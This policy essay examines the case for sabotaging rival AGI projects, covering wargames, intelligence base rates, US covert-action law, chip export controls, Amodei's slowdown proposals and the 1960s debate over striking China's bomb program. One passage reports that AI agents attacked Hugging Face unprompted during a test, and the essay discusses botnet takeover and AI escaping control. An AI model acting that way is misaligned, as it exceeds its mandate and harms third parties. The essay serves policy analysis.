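An American official might reply that a democracy can be trusted with AGI and a one-party state cannot. Many of America's allies would probably agree, but China's leaders would not, and they would decide whether to attack an American data center. They could also cite the American argument as a precedent.

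*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a response in China's state-run Global Times, compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism. It warns that the global digital order could collapse once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can be labeled a "strategic threat". The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese data centers, but its warning fairly describes a rule that lets each country decide for itself what counts as a threat.

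### Rehearsing the decision

RAND has already run exercises similar to the one Stokes recommends. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. Participants advise the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

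The participants' definitions of AGI affected how much time they thought the government had, and therefore what they advised it to do. Those who expected AGI to give an advantage to the first country to develop it favored a more aggressive response, which would have required "short-circuiting" the government's usual procedures. Participants who cared more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China, while those who cared more about falling behind wanted to slow China down or speed up the United States.

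Procedure may not prevent a mistaken strike. The officials who define AGI as a sudden and decisive advantage are also the most likely to think there is no time for the usual checks. Skipping those checks would exclude the people who could tell them if their definition was wrong.

The participants also struggled to judge whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage, which suggests they didn't think the government could do this yet.

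Two Moonshots is one of nine scenarios in a larger series. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 sessions of about two hours each and more than 1,400 player hours in total. The players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. These figures imply 13 or 14 players per session, so if Two Moonshots was typical, around 80 people took part in its six runs.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a newer game that deals with sabotage more directly. RAND designed it to study when competitors in the AI race turn to preventive action (from cyberattacks to military force), how players' beliefs about AI timelines affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so it is too early to treat them as evidence of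 how often real governments would attack.

Even a finished series of games would be poor evidence of that. Suppose players chose sabotage in three runs out of six. If the runs were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12 to 88 percent. The players also know they face no real retaliation. And a group of Americans can't show what Xi Jinping would do.

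Games are better at revealing how people reason. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that when a game is played only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why players reach their decisions. The finding about definitions concerns how players reasoned. To measure how much the definition affects their decisions, researchers would need what the article calls analytic games, which repeat a scenario many times while holding most conditions fixed. RAND could give every group the same intelligence reports, but give half of the groups one definition of AGI and half another, then compare how many in each half recommend an attack.

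### How often a warning would be right

How much a president should trust a warning depends partly on what share of suspected projects are really dangerous. The hypothetical intelligence service in the first section catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If 5 percent of suspected Chinese projects are near the AGI threshold, only about 32 percent of its warnings are correct.

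The 5 percent is the base rate, the share of suspected projects that are near the threshold before anyone looks at the evidence on a particular one. If *b* is the base rate, the share of correct warnings is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

The result changes a great deal with *b*, even though the intelligence service is equally good in every row below.

| Base rate | Correct warnings per 1,000 projects | False warnings per 1,000 projects | Share of warnings that are correct |
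|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A president who followed the first section's example would strike whenever the chance of danger was above about 9 percent. Given the same intelligence about the site, that president would hold back if the base rate were 1 percent and attack if it were 5 percent.

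Officials can't look up the true base rate of dangerous Chinese AGI projects, the way a doctor reading a cancer test can look up how common the disease is at the patient's age, because there are no past projects to count. They have to start from their general beliefs about AI and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread in American policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. An official who holds the first belief will start with a higher estimate of the base rate. The third belief makes missing a real danger seem worse, so a strike seems worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

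Some China specialists would start much lower. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Stokes is less definite. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Neither view rules out a single company building AGI without much government encouragement.

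The share of correct warnings also depends on how "near AGI" is defined. Perhaps 20 percent of suspected projects qualify if it means close to doing most office work, but it might be 1 percent if it means close to fully autonomous recursion, the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja favor. In this example, switching from the first definition to the second would lower the share of correct warnings from 69 percent to 8 percent. In practice, detection would probably change too, since projects that meet one definition may be easier to spy on than projects that meet the other.

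A second source can help a lot if it is independent. In the example, a project near the threshold is nine times as likely to set off a warning as one that is not, so each warning multiplies the odds that a project is near the threshold by nine. A base rate of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. One warning raises them to 9 to 19, or 32 percent, and a second raises them to 81 to 19, or 81 percent. But if both warnings come from the same informant, the second adds nothing. This problem contributed to the intelligence failure over Iraq in 2003.

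The agencies could also demand stronger evidence before they issue a warning. Suppose this cuts false alarms from 10 percent to 2 percent but also cuts detection from 90 percent to 60 percent. At a base rate of 5 percent, 61 percent of the warnings would be correct, but the agencies would miss 20 of the 50 real cases in every 1,000 projects, up from 5. Someone has to choose between the two standards of evidence, and the choice depends on how bad each error would be.

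Even a correct warning means only that China is close to AGI, which, if Stokes is right, is still some way from dominance. Suppose one in four such projects would give China a dangerous advantage. A 32 percent chance that China is near AGI then implies an 8 percent chance of a dangerous advantage, slightly below the 9 percent at which the president would strike. Including the risk of losing control of the AI could raise the total above 9 percent again.

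### Who could lawfully order sabotage

American law leaves the decision largely to the president, but when the rest of the government learns of it depends on which agency carries it out.

If the CIA secretly corrupts a Chinese training run, that is covert action, an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. The president must sign a finding that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the written finding can follow within 48 hours. The president normally has to notify the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or give notice afterwards and explain the delay.

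The finding does not have to show that the target is dangerous. Keeping the American lead in AI could count as a foreign policy objective, so a president could lawfully approve sabotaging a project that nobody thought would escape control or threaten American survival. Stealing the project's files to learn about it would not need a finding, because the law exempts operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence.

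The military has another route, which Congress affirmed in 2018: the defense secretary can conduct clandestine cyber operations, with proper authorization, even short of war. An operation that meets the law's conditions counts as traditional military activity and falls outside the rules for covert action. If the operation is sensitive, the defense secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after it. So if military hackers rather than the CIA corrupt the training run, there may be no presidential finding, and Congress may not hear about it until afterwards.

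To order a missile strike, the president would rely on constitutional authority as commander in chief. Justice Department lawyers have argued that a president can use force without Congress when it serves important national interests and the expected fighting would fall short of war in its nature, scope and duration. An attack on a data center in China would be hard to justify under that test, because the expected fighting would have to include possible retaliation by a nuclear power. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to consult Congress beforehand "in every possible instance", report within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and end their involvement after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress approves. These time limits would do little to restrain an attack that ended within an hour.

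### Who outside the executive would check the claim

Within the executive branch, intelligence agencies can record their disagreements with one another, but the president can ignore them. Anyone outside the executive branch probably has the best chance to challenge the evidence before an attack when the intelligence committees get advance notice of a covert action. Members can ask how the CIA knows what the data center is doing, object in private and try to cut off money for later operations, but they can't veto this one. They also depend on the agencies for most of their evidence, and if only eight members know, they may be unable to consult an AI expert.

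The defense committees may review a military cyber operation only after it is over. After an open strike, all of Congress could debate the evidence, but the president would probably veto a bill to stop further attacks, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress can also investigate later, as it did after the invasion of Iraq.

If the United States wrongly bombed a Chinese data center, the owner would probably get no help from American courts. In 1998 President Clinton ordered a missile strike on the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which his administration linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal of their suit without deciding who was right, because it considered the president's reasons for the attack a political question.

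### What is known about China's procedure

Much less is publicly known about how China would decide whether to attack an American project. The armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, who also leads the Communist Party and its national security commission. The military has had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024, and the Ministry of State Security has its own hackers and spies. Outsiders don't know which of these bodies would assess an American laboratory, or how their assessment would reach Xi.

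China's constitution gives its legislature the power to decide on war and peace, but the party controls the legislature, and there is no sign that lawmakers would review a secret operation. No published Chinese law appears to require anything like an American covert action finding, which must be reported to people outside the executive. Beijing has also not said publicly what level of American AI progress it would consider intolerable.

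There is better evidence about what China could do. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American energy, water and communications companies. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. Data centers need power and cooling, so similar access could be useful against an AI project, although the agencies did not say this was the hackers' purpose.

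## Chip controls and calls to slow down: safety and advantage in one policy

The United States already holds back Chinese AI without sabotaging it. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train and run advanced models, and of the machines used to make those chips. Like a decision to sabotage, an export control requires a government to judge the AI of a country it is competing with. But officials have to publish export rules and usually explain them, so outsiders can compare the stated reasons with what the government does next.

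Chip controls also do much less harm than a strike. By the first section's formula, a competitor can gain from acting against even a harmless project if the benefit of setting back the rival outweighs the harm from a mistake. A chip ban kills nobody and a later government can lift it, so a mistaken ban does fairly little harm, while the benefit may be as large as with sabotage. A ban alone is therefore weak evidence that the government thinks Chinese AI is dangerous.

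### The official reasons, 2022 to 2026

When the Commerce Department announced the first controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason. He said the United States used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead, but in technologies such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

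Transformer traces the policy partly to fear that the first country to reach AGI would gain a strategic monopoly. Neither of the official reasons for the policy was that Chinese AI might escape control.

The 2022 rule covered chips that matched Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip from 2020, in both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia then designed versions for China with slower connections, and in October 2023 the department closed that loophole. The limit on processing power stayed the same while American chips improved, so the gap between those chips and the ones China could buy would grow every year. A fixed limit makes sense for either safety or advantage. If a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in Chinese hands, the limit shouldn't rise just because American chips get faster. A fixed limit also serves the aim of widening the American lead.

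The Commerce Department set the threshold and judged the facts, in consultation with other agencies. Its authority comes from a 2018 law that exempts most export control decisions from ordinary court review. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States replied that the organization cannot review a country's national security decisions. Trade rules let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security, and the United States reads those words as letting each state decide for itself when the exception applies.

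In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. The White House warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people build weapons of mass destruction and launch cyberattacks. In the same announcement, it said the world's AI should run "on American rails", which is a commercial and strategic goal.

President Trump withdrew that extension in May 2025. His administration had already tightened the rules in April by stopping sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, saying it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration reversed that decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that selling China enough chips would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the reversal as an attempt to return to the years before October 2022, when China could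 buy chips somewhat behind the best. In August the government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD export such chips in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds. Speakers on a Lawfare podcast debated whether this was legal, since the payment looks like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids.

The policy contradicted itself most clearly on December 8, 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, if the government received a 25 percent cut. The same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced a case against people who had smuggled H100 and H200 chips to China, and called the chips integral to modern military applications. A CNAS commentary (2025) argued that the sales directly contradicted the administration's goal of technological preeminence, and that China was unlikely to stay dependent on American chips given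 Beijing's drive for self-reliance.

The administration formally lifted the H200 ban in January 2026. According to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal': security expert*, the Commerce Department cleared sales to ten large Chinese technology companies in May. But Lutnick testified that no sales were final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle, The Washington Times reported. In September, NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* still described Beijing as avoiding the H200 to develop its own chip industry.

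If an H200 in a Chinese data center is dangerous, a 25 percent payment does not make it safe, because the chip can train the same models in 2026 that it could when its sale was illegal. Officials could answer that selling older chips slows the growth of Chinese chipmakers and that the United States keeps its best chips for itself. This is a reasonable argument about preserving a lead, but officials who make it give up the claim that a fixed amount of computing power is too dangerous for China to have.

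The sales don't fit a simple pursuit of dominance very well either. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* argues that the United States has no coherent technology strategy and is auctioning access to the highest bidder. The government also had a new reason to be careful, because China can restrict exports of rare earths, the metals used in missiles and drones. In a 2025 truce, China guaranteed supplies in return for lower tariffs. American policy could therefore soften even if no official had decided that Chinese AI was less dangerous.

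By May 2026, at least one senior official was citing loss of control. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponization and "runaway AI" as the two risks that demanded the leaders' attention. But Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes the White House's AI Action Plan, which calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," and concludes that technology executives and officials use the Chinese threat as a pretext for an unpopular AI boom. The plan's wording is evidence that dominance is a goal, but it can't show that the fear is insincere, because people can want to dominate a rival they fear.

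### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called on AI developers to improve their models more slowly. It was the most detailed attempt to join safety and advantage. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a company that competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from restrictions on them.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. The second is that during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

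Amodei's plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer.

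In a passage quoted by TechRadar, he also says he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies by a margin "as large as possible", so that they have time to be careful. To that end, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) adds that he wants a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad. He would also stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American models without permission, a practice known as distillation.

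A lead gives the United States time for safety work, but a seven-month lead gives it only seven months. Suppose the United States drops to half speed while China carries on at full speed. After 14 months the two are level. The United States has taken 14 months to make seven months of progress, which gives it seven extra months for safety work but uses up its lead. A different pace changes how long this takes, but the total delay can't exceed the lead. To get the year or two that Amodei wants, the United States would need a bigger lead or a slower China, which may be why he asks for both chip controls and coordination.

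China might slow down without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they learn from American models and methods. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from. Suppose that halving the American pace cut China's to three-quarters. The lead in the previous example would then last 28 months instead of 14, and the United States would gain 14 months for safety work.

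ChinaTalk concludes that restricting what American companies can use, such as computing power or automated research, would shrink the American lead but probably not erase it. Holding finished models back for testing might not shrink the lead at all and could even widen it, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is also optimistic. He points to an American advantage of about nine to one in AI computing power. This advantage should matter more as AIs take over research, because more chips can then run more AI researchers. He considers several ways this could fail, including China pooling its chips while American companies keep theirs separate.

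If these estimates are right, the United States can exercise some caution now without first widening its lead. Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

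The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticizes the plan using a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its variables include the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other player sprints to overtake it. The model suggests that the sprint ends when the trailing player comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. By that reasoning, evidence about AI accidents would slow China more than an export ban would. Amodei has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

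### Beijing's answer

Two days after Amodei published his essay, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about it. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that appeared to be about security but was full of provisions to contain China. Responding separately to American complaints about distillation, China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

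These replies criticize Amodei's motive but don't address his evidence about dangerous agents. They are a weak answer to the safety argument, since the agents attacked Hugging Face regardless of what Amodei thinks of China. They make more sense as a response to the policy, which would hold China back whether or not Chinese laboratories were careful.

Chinese leaders do not deny that AI could escape human control. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to always remain under human control. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a safety framework that went further, listing the risk that a future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and try to seize control from people. In November 2024, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), Xi agreed with Biden that a human must control any decision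 to use a nuclear weapon.

The Chinese leadership's more recent public worries emphasize misuse. *Китай отговори*, from the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that uncontrolled misuse of AI could threaten political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure. A government could fear all of that without worrying that an AI would act on its own. The report also describes Beijing as strict about AI at home but unwilling to accept outside limits on developing it.

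Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question for Washington is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again recommended coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." This could work if China fears an AI catastrophe enough to cooperate on bad terms. Otherwise, Beijing has to consider how a slowdown would affect its position relative to the United States.

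After DeepSeek's r1 model matched recent American ones, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) that collaboration was the rational American response. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they still favor cooperation but add pressure, wanting the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. They argue that China will not accept a slowdown that puts it permanently in second place.

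If the United States used chip controls to regulate the pace of AI development, it would have to keep them in place to maintain a lead "as large as possible." But to get a deal, it would have to be willing to relax them once China accepted limits, and China would have to believe that it would do so. Washington has banned and unbanned chips several times for reasons unrelated to Chinese safety practices, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that its own caution would be rewarded.

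### Whether anyone can separate the motives

A government might sincerely fear that a careless AI project could kill millions of people and believe that its own laboratories are the most careful in the world. It would want those laboratories to stay ahead, so it would deny chips to less careful countries and refuse to slow down alone. A government that only wanted to dominate its rivals would do the same things, so an observer can't infer a government's motive from these policies.

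For the first government, being ahead is part of the safety plan. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow and that both countries would race recklessly. It considers a large American lead more plausible and argues that such a lead would leave room for safety work. In a May 2026 essay, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei said in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If safety means control by the right country, evidence about safety cannot show that the country isn't also seeking power. Beijing can make the same argument for its own lead, and it presumably trusts its own laboratories more than Anthropic's.

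A government that wants a lead in order to be careful looks the same as one that wants dominance until it gets ahead. The difference should eventually show in how it uses its lead. A government that wants time to be careful should slow down once it has that time, and should accept a smaller lead if its rival agrees to slow down too. Neither choice makes sense for a government that wants dominance.

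The opposing argument still has some force, because a frightened government may never feel that its lead is large enough. The officials Qian questioned in Washington could not say how large a lead would justify slowing down. Without such a number, an outsider can't tell whether the United States is still building its lead in order to slow down later.

### Costly signals, with numbers

In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev sent a well-known costly signal by announcing that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that such concessions persuaded Western leaders because a Soviet government planning to expand would not have made them. Gorbachev's speeches about peace were less persuasive, since an aggressive leader could have given the same ones.

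Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to be safety-minded or dominance-minded, so the odds are 1 to 1. New evidence multiplies those odds, as it did with the intelligence warnings in the previous section. Here the multiplier is the ratio of the two chances in each row. The figures are invented.

| What the state does | Chance if safety-minded | Chance if dominance-minded | New odds that it is safety-minded |
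|---|---|---|---|
| Says its policy is about safety | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |
| Accepts a costly pause | 60% | 10% | 6 to 1 |
| Refuses a costly pause | 40% | 90% | 4 to 9 |
| Accepts a cheap pause | 90% | 75% | 6 to 5 |

Safety-minded and advantage-seeking states would both claim to care about safety, so the claim leaves the probability that a state is safety-minded at 50 percent. If the state accepts a pause that would set it back, that probability rises to about 86 percent. If it refuses, the probability falls to about 31 percent. Refusal is far from proof of bad intentions, because a safety-minded state might refuse for fear that its rival would cheat.

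A pause that sacrifices little raises the probability only to about 55 percent. This is a problem for people who want the United States to slow down. Parrack argues that America can pace itself without giving up much, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules activists ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If Washington slows down because such arguments persuade it that it would lose little, Beijing would learn less from the slowdown.

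What a state would lose by slowing down also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. In a mutual pause, the United States would give up a chance to extend its lead, while China would give up its chance to catch up but would no longer have to fear a sudden American breakthrough. China might welcome a pause for purely competitive reasons if it expected to fall further behind, but even a safety-minded Chinese government might reject one if it expected to catch up soon.

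### Four tests of motive

The logic of costly signals suggests four tests for a state that restricts a rival's AI on safety grounds: whether it applies the rule to itself, accepts inspection, chooses the measure that least enlarges its lead, and gives up gains. A state seeking dominance should lose more by passing each test than a state seeking safety would. No government or treaty has adopted these tests.

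The United States does a poor job of applying the rule to itself. Chip controls limit Chinese computing power while American companies build the largest data centers they can afford, and no federal law limits how fast those companies may advance. In September, Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins." Amodei's proposals do better, because they would also bind American companies. In his November essay, he asks for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which is essentially what MAIM's supporters want to deter. China has strict domestic rules, but Vesti.bg describes them as dealing with public content and the security of systems, while Beijing continues to push AI development. China has therefore given little evidence that it would accept the limits it might one day demand of an American project.

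Neither government lets the other inspect its frontier laboratories. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but The New Indian Express notes that the company invites and contracts them and keeps a narrow power to redact their findings. Bank examiners, by contrast, work for the regulator. Even fully independent evaluators would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them. A safety-minded state might have honest reasons to refuse foreign inspectors, since they could steal its methods, so refusing inspection is weaker evidence than refusing to pause. Refusing an inspection method that protected the state's secrets would be more telling.

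A government worried about a Chinese AI escaping could share safety techniques, sell chips only to data centers that accept monitoring, or exchange accident reports, and the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for incidents. These measures would do relatively little to increase the American lead. A general chip ban would increase it a great deal, and would also restrict Chinese hospitals and translation services that threaten nobody. But a ban is easier to enforce than rules about how customers use chips, so a government concerned about safety might still prefer it. For the country that is behind, the same test is which measure does least to help it catch up. A Chinese demand to lift all chip controls in the name of safety would fail that test, because lifting them would help China catch up enormously.

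Giving up gains is the hardest sign of concern for safety to fake, but observers have to check what a state got in return. In the H200 decision, the United States gave up some of its lead in exchange for a share of the revenue, so the decision isn't evidence of concern for safety. China has passed up H200 chips that its laboratories could use, but it did so to build its own chip industry. Both governments have accepted losses for economic or strategic reasons, and neither appears to have publicly given up a major AI advantage to make the world safer. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons applied equally to both, which counts in its favor, but they probably gave up little, since neither was known to want an AI in charge of launching missiles.

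Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that the company sometimes does the right thing despite short-term harm to itself, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. A sacrifice reveals a motive only if the company or state could have avoided it. The New Indian Express similarly complains that none of the executives who endorsed Amodei's first essay within two days named a rate of progress they would accept, so they gave up nothing by supporting it.

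By these tests, neither government has given the other much reason to believe its claims of danger. The evidence about motive is weaker against China, because China has less of a lead to give up and the terms on offer would keep it behind. Either government could improve its record through months or years of visible restraint. But an intelligence service that suspects recursive self-improvement and wants to act within the week would have to rely on its government's existing record.

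## China's bomb, 1961 to 1964: a strike considered and rejected

In the early 1960s, American officials spent more than three years considering how to stop China from building a nuclear bomb. They discussed bombing its facilities, sending saboteurs and asking the Soviet Union to help, but finally let China test its bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the episode as a precedent for MAIM. It is probably the closest precedent, because the strongest state in the world was considering sabotage against another great power. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

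### What intelligence got wrong

American analysts knew China was trying to build a bomb, but they were wrong about how, where and when. A first bomb can use plutonium, made in a reactor, or highly enriched uranium, made in a plant that separates the useful form of uranium from the rest. Earlier nuclear powers had begun with plutonium, so the analysts assumed China would too.

In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in northern China. It resembled a French plutonium plant, and analysts decided it contained a reactor, but it actually processed uranium. They paid less attention to the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which seemed to have fewer than half the compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory uranium in January 1964.

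The forecasts of China's first test were at first too early and then too late.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected first test |
|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | National intelligence estimate | Most probably 1963 |
| February 1961 | Air Force | Possibly late 1961 |
| April 1962 | National intelligence estimate | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years |
| July 1963 | National intelligence estimate | Early 1964 at best, more likely late 1964 or 1965 |
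| August 1964 | National intelligence estimate | After the end of 1964 |
| October 15, 1964 | CIA scientists | Within six to eight months, possibly at any time |

China tested its bomb on October 16, 1964. In August, American analysts had expected no test that year. Satellites had photographed a tower at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and the analysts correctly concluded that the site could be ready in two months, but they thought China would not have enough plutonium. According to a CIA memo in the State Department's published records, they considered the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou too incomplete to help. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, doubted that China would put up a tower without planning to use it soon.

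In 1964 American planners knew of two production sites, Baotou and Lanzhou, and were wrong about what Baotou made. By August 19, Chinese workers at a third site, Jiuquan, had assembled the test device with its nuclear core. Bombing Baotou and Lanzhou in September would therefore probably not have prevented the October test, although it would have slowed the production of more bombs.

### Kennedy's threshold

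In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that President Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to act unless China gave up its program. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s onward, and he feared for the American position in Asia. Other officials worried that China's neighbors would move closer to Beijing, or that India would build a bomb of its own.

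Burr and Richelson found that nobody in the government prepared a comprehensive analysis of the problem during Kennedy's first two years. The July 1963 intelligence estimate predicted no major change in Chinese foreign policy, but also a more assertive China. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in a footnote that these conclusions seemed contradictory. Kennedy had in effect set the threshold at any Chinese bomb before anyone had worked out what such a bomb would do.

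### Bombers, commandos and an "accidental drop"

The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officers, how to make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1963 they replied with options ranging from propaganda and blockades to sabotage by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, air attacks, and the use of a small nuclear weapon on one Chinese target. But the chiefs had little confidence in force and saw "no guarantee" that any method would work, according to Burr and Richelson's (2001) guide to the documents, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. They also thought an American attack would be much less likely to escalate if the Soviet Union cooperated.

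In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, Taiwan's security chief and the son of its leader, proposed sending commandos if the Americans supplied transport. Kennedy asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou without being shot down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had said the day before that the operation was feasible. Kennedy was wary after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and wanted realistic plans. The two governments agreed to set up a group to study such raids, but no details of its work are available.

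Some officials hoped to hide American responsibility. William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled Kennedy musing about sending "an anonymous airplane". Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reports that Foster himself raised the idea of an "accidental drop" in June 1963, and questions how anyone could have staged an accident so deep inside China. If such a deception had worked, the public would not have known there was a decision to review.

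McGeorge Bundy later dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent," but documents show that the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963. The plan is only weak evidence that Kennedy would have ordered an attack, because armed forces plan for many wars that their governments never intend to start.

### The approach to Moscow

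Kennedy hoped the growing hostility between China and the Soviet Union would make Moscow a partner. In May 1963 Bundy suggested a private discussion of the Chinese program to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who changed the subject to American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other allies. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up those plans in exchange for Soviet cooperation, but Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, objected that too many allies were involved.

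In July, Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a test ban. He told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that having the bomb would make China more restrained, and that whoever lacked nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest."

Soviet consent would have been the closest thing to outside approval, but the Soviet Union was not impartial. Khrushchev was trying to hold together the communist movement he led, and plotting with Washington against another communist state would have badly damaged him if it leaked. In 1969, during fighting on the Chinese border, the Soviet Union itself threatened action against China's nuclear weapons.

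### Why Robert Johnson expected less harm

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, wrote the first detailed analysis of what a Chinese bomb would change. He worked with officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies. *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability* (Johnson, 1963) concludes that the bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia for the indefinite future.

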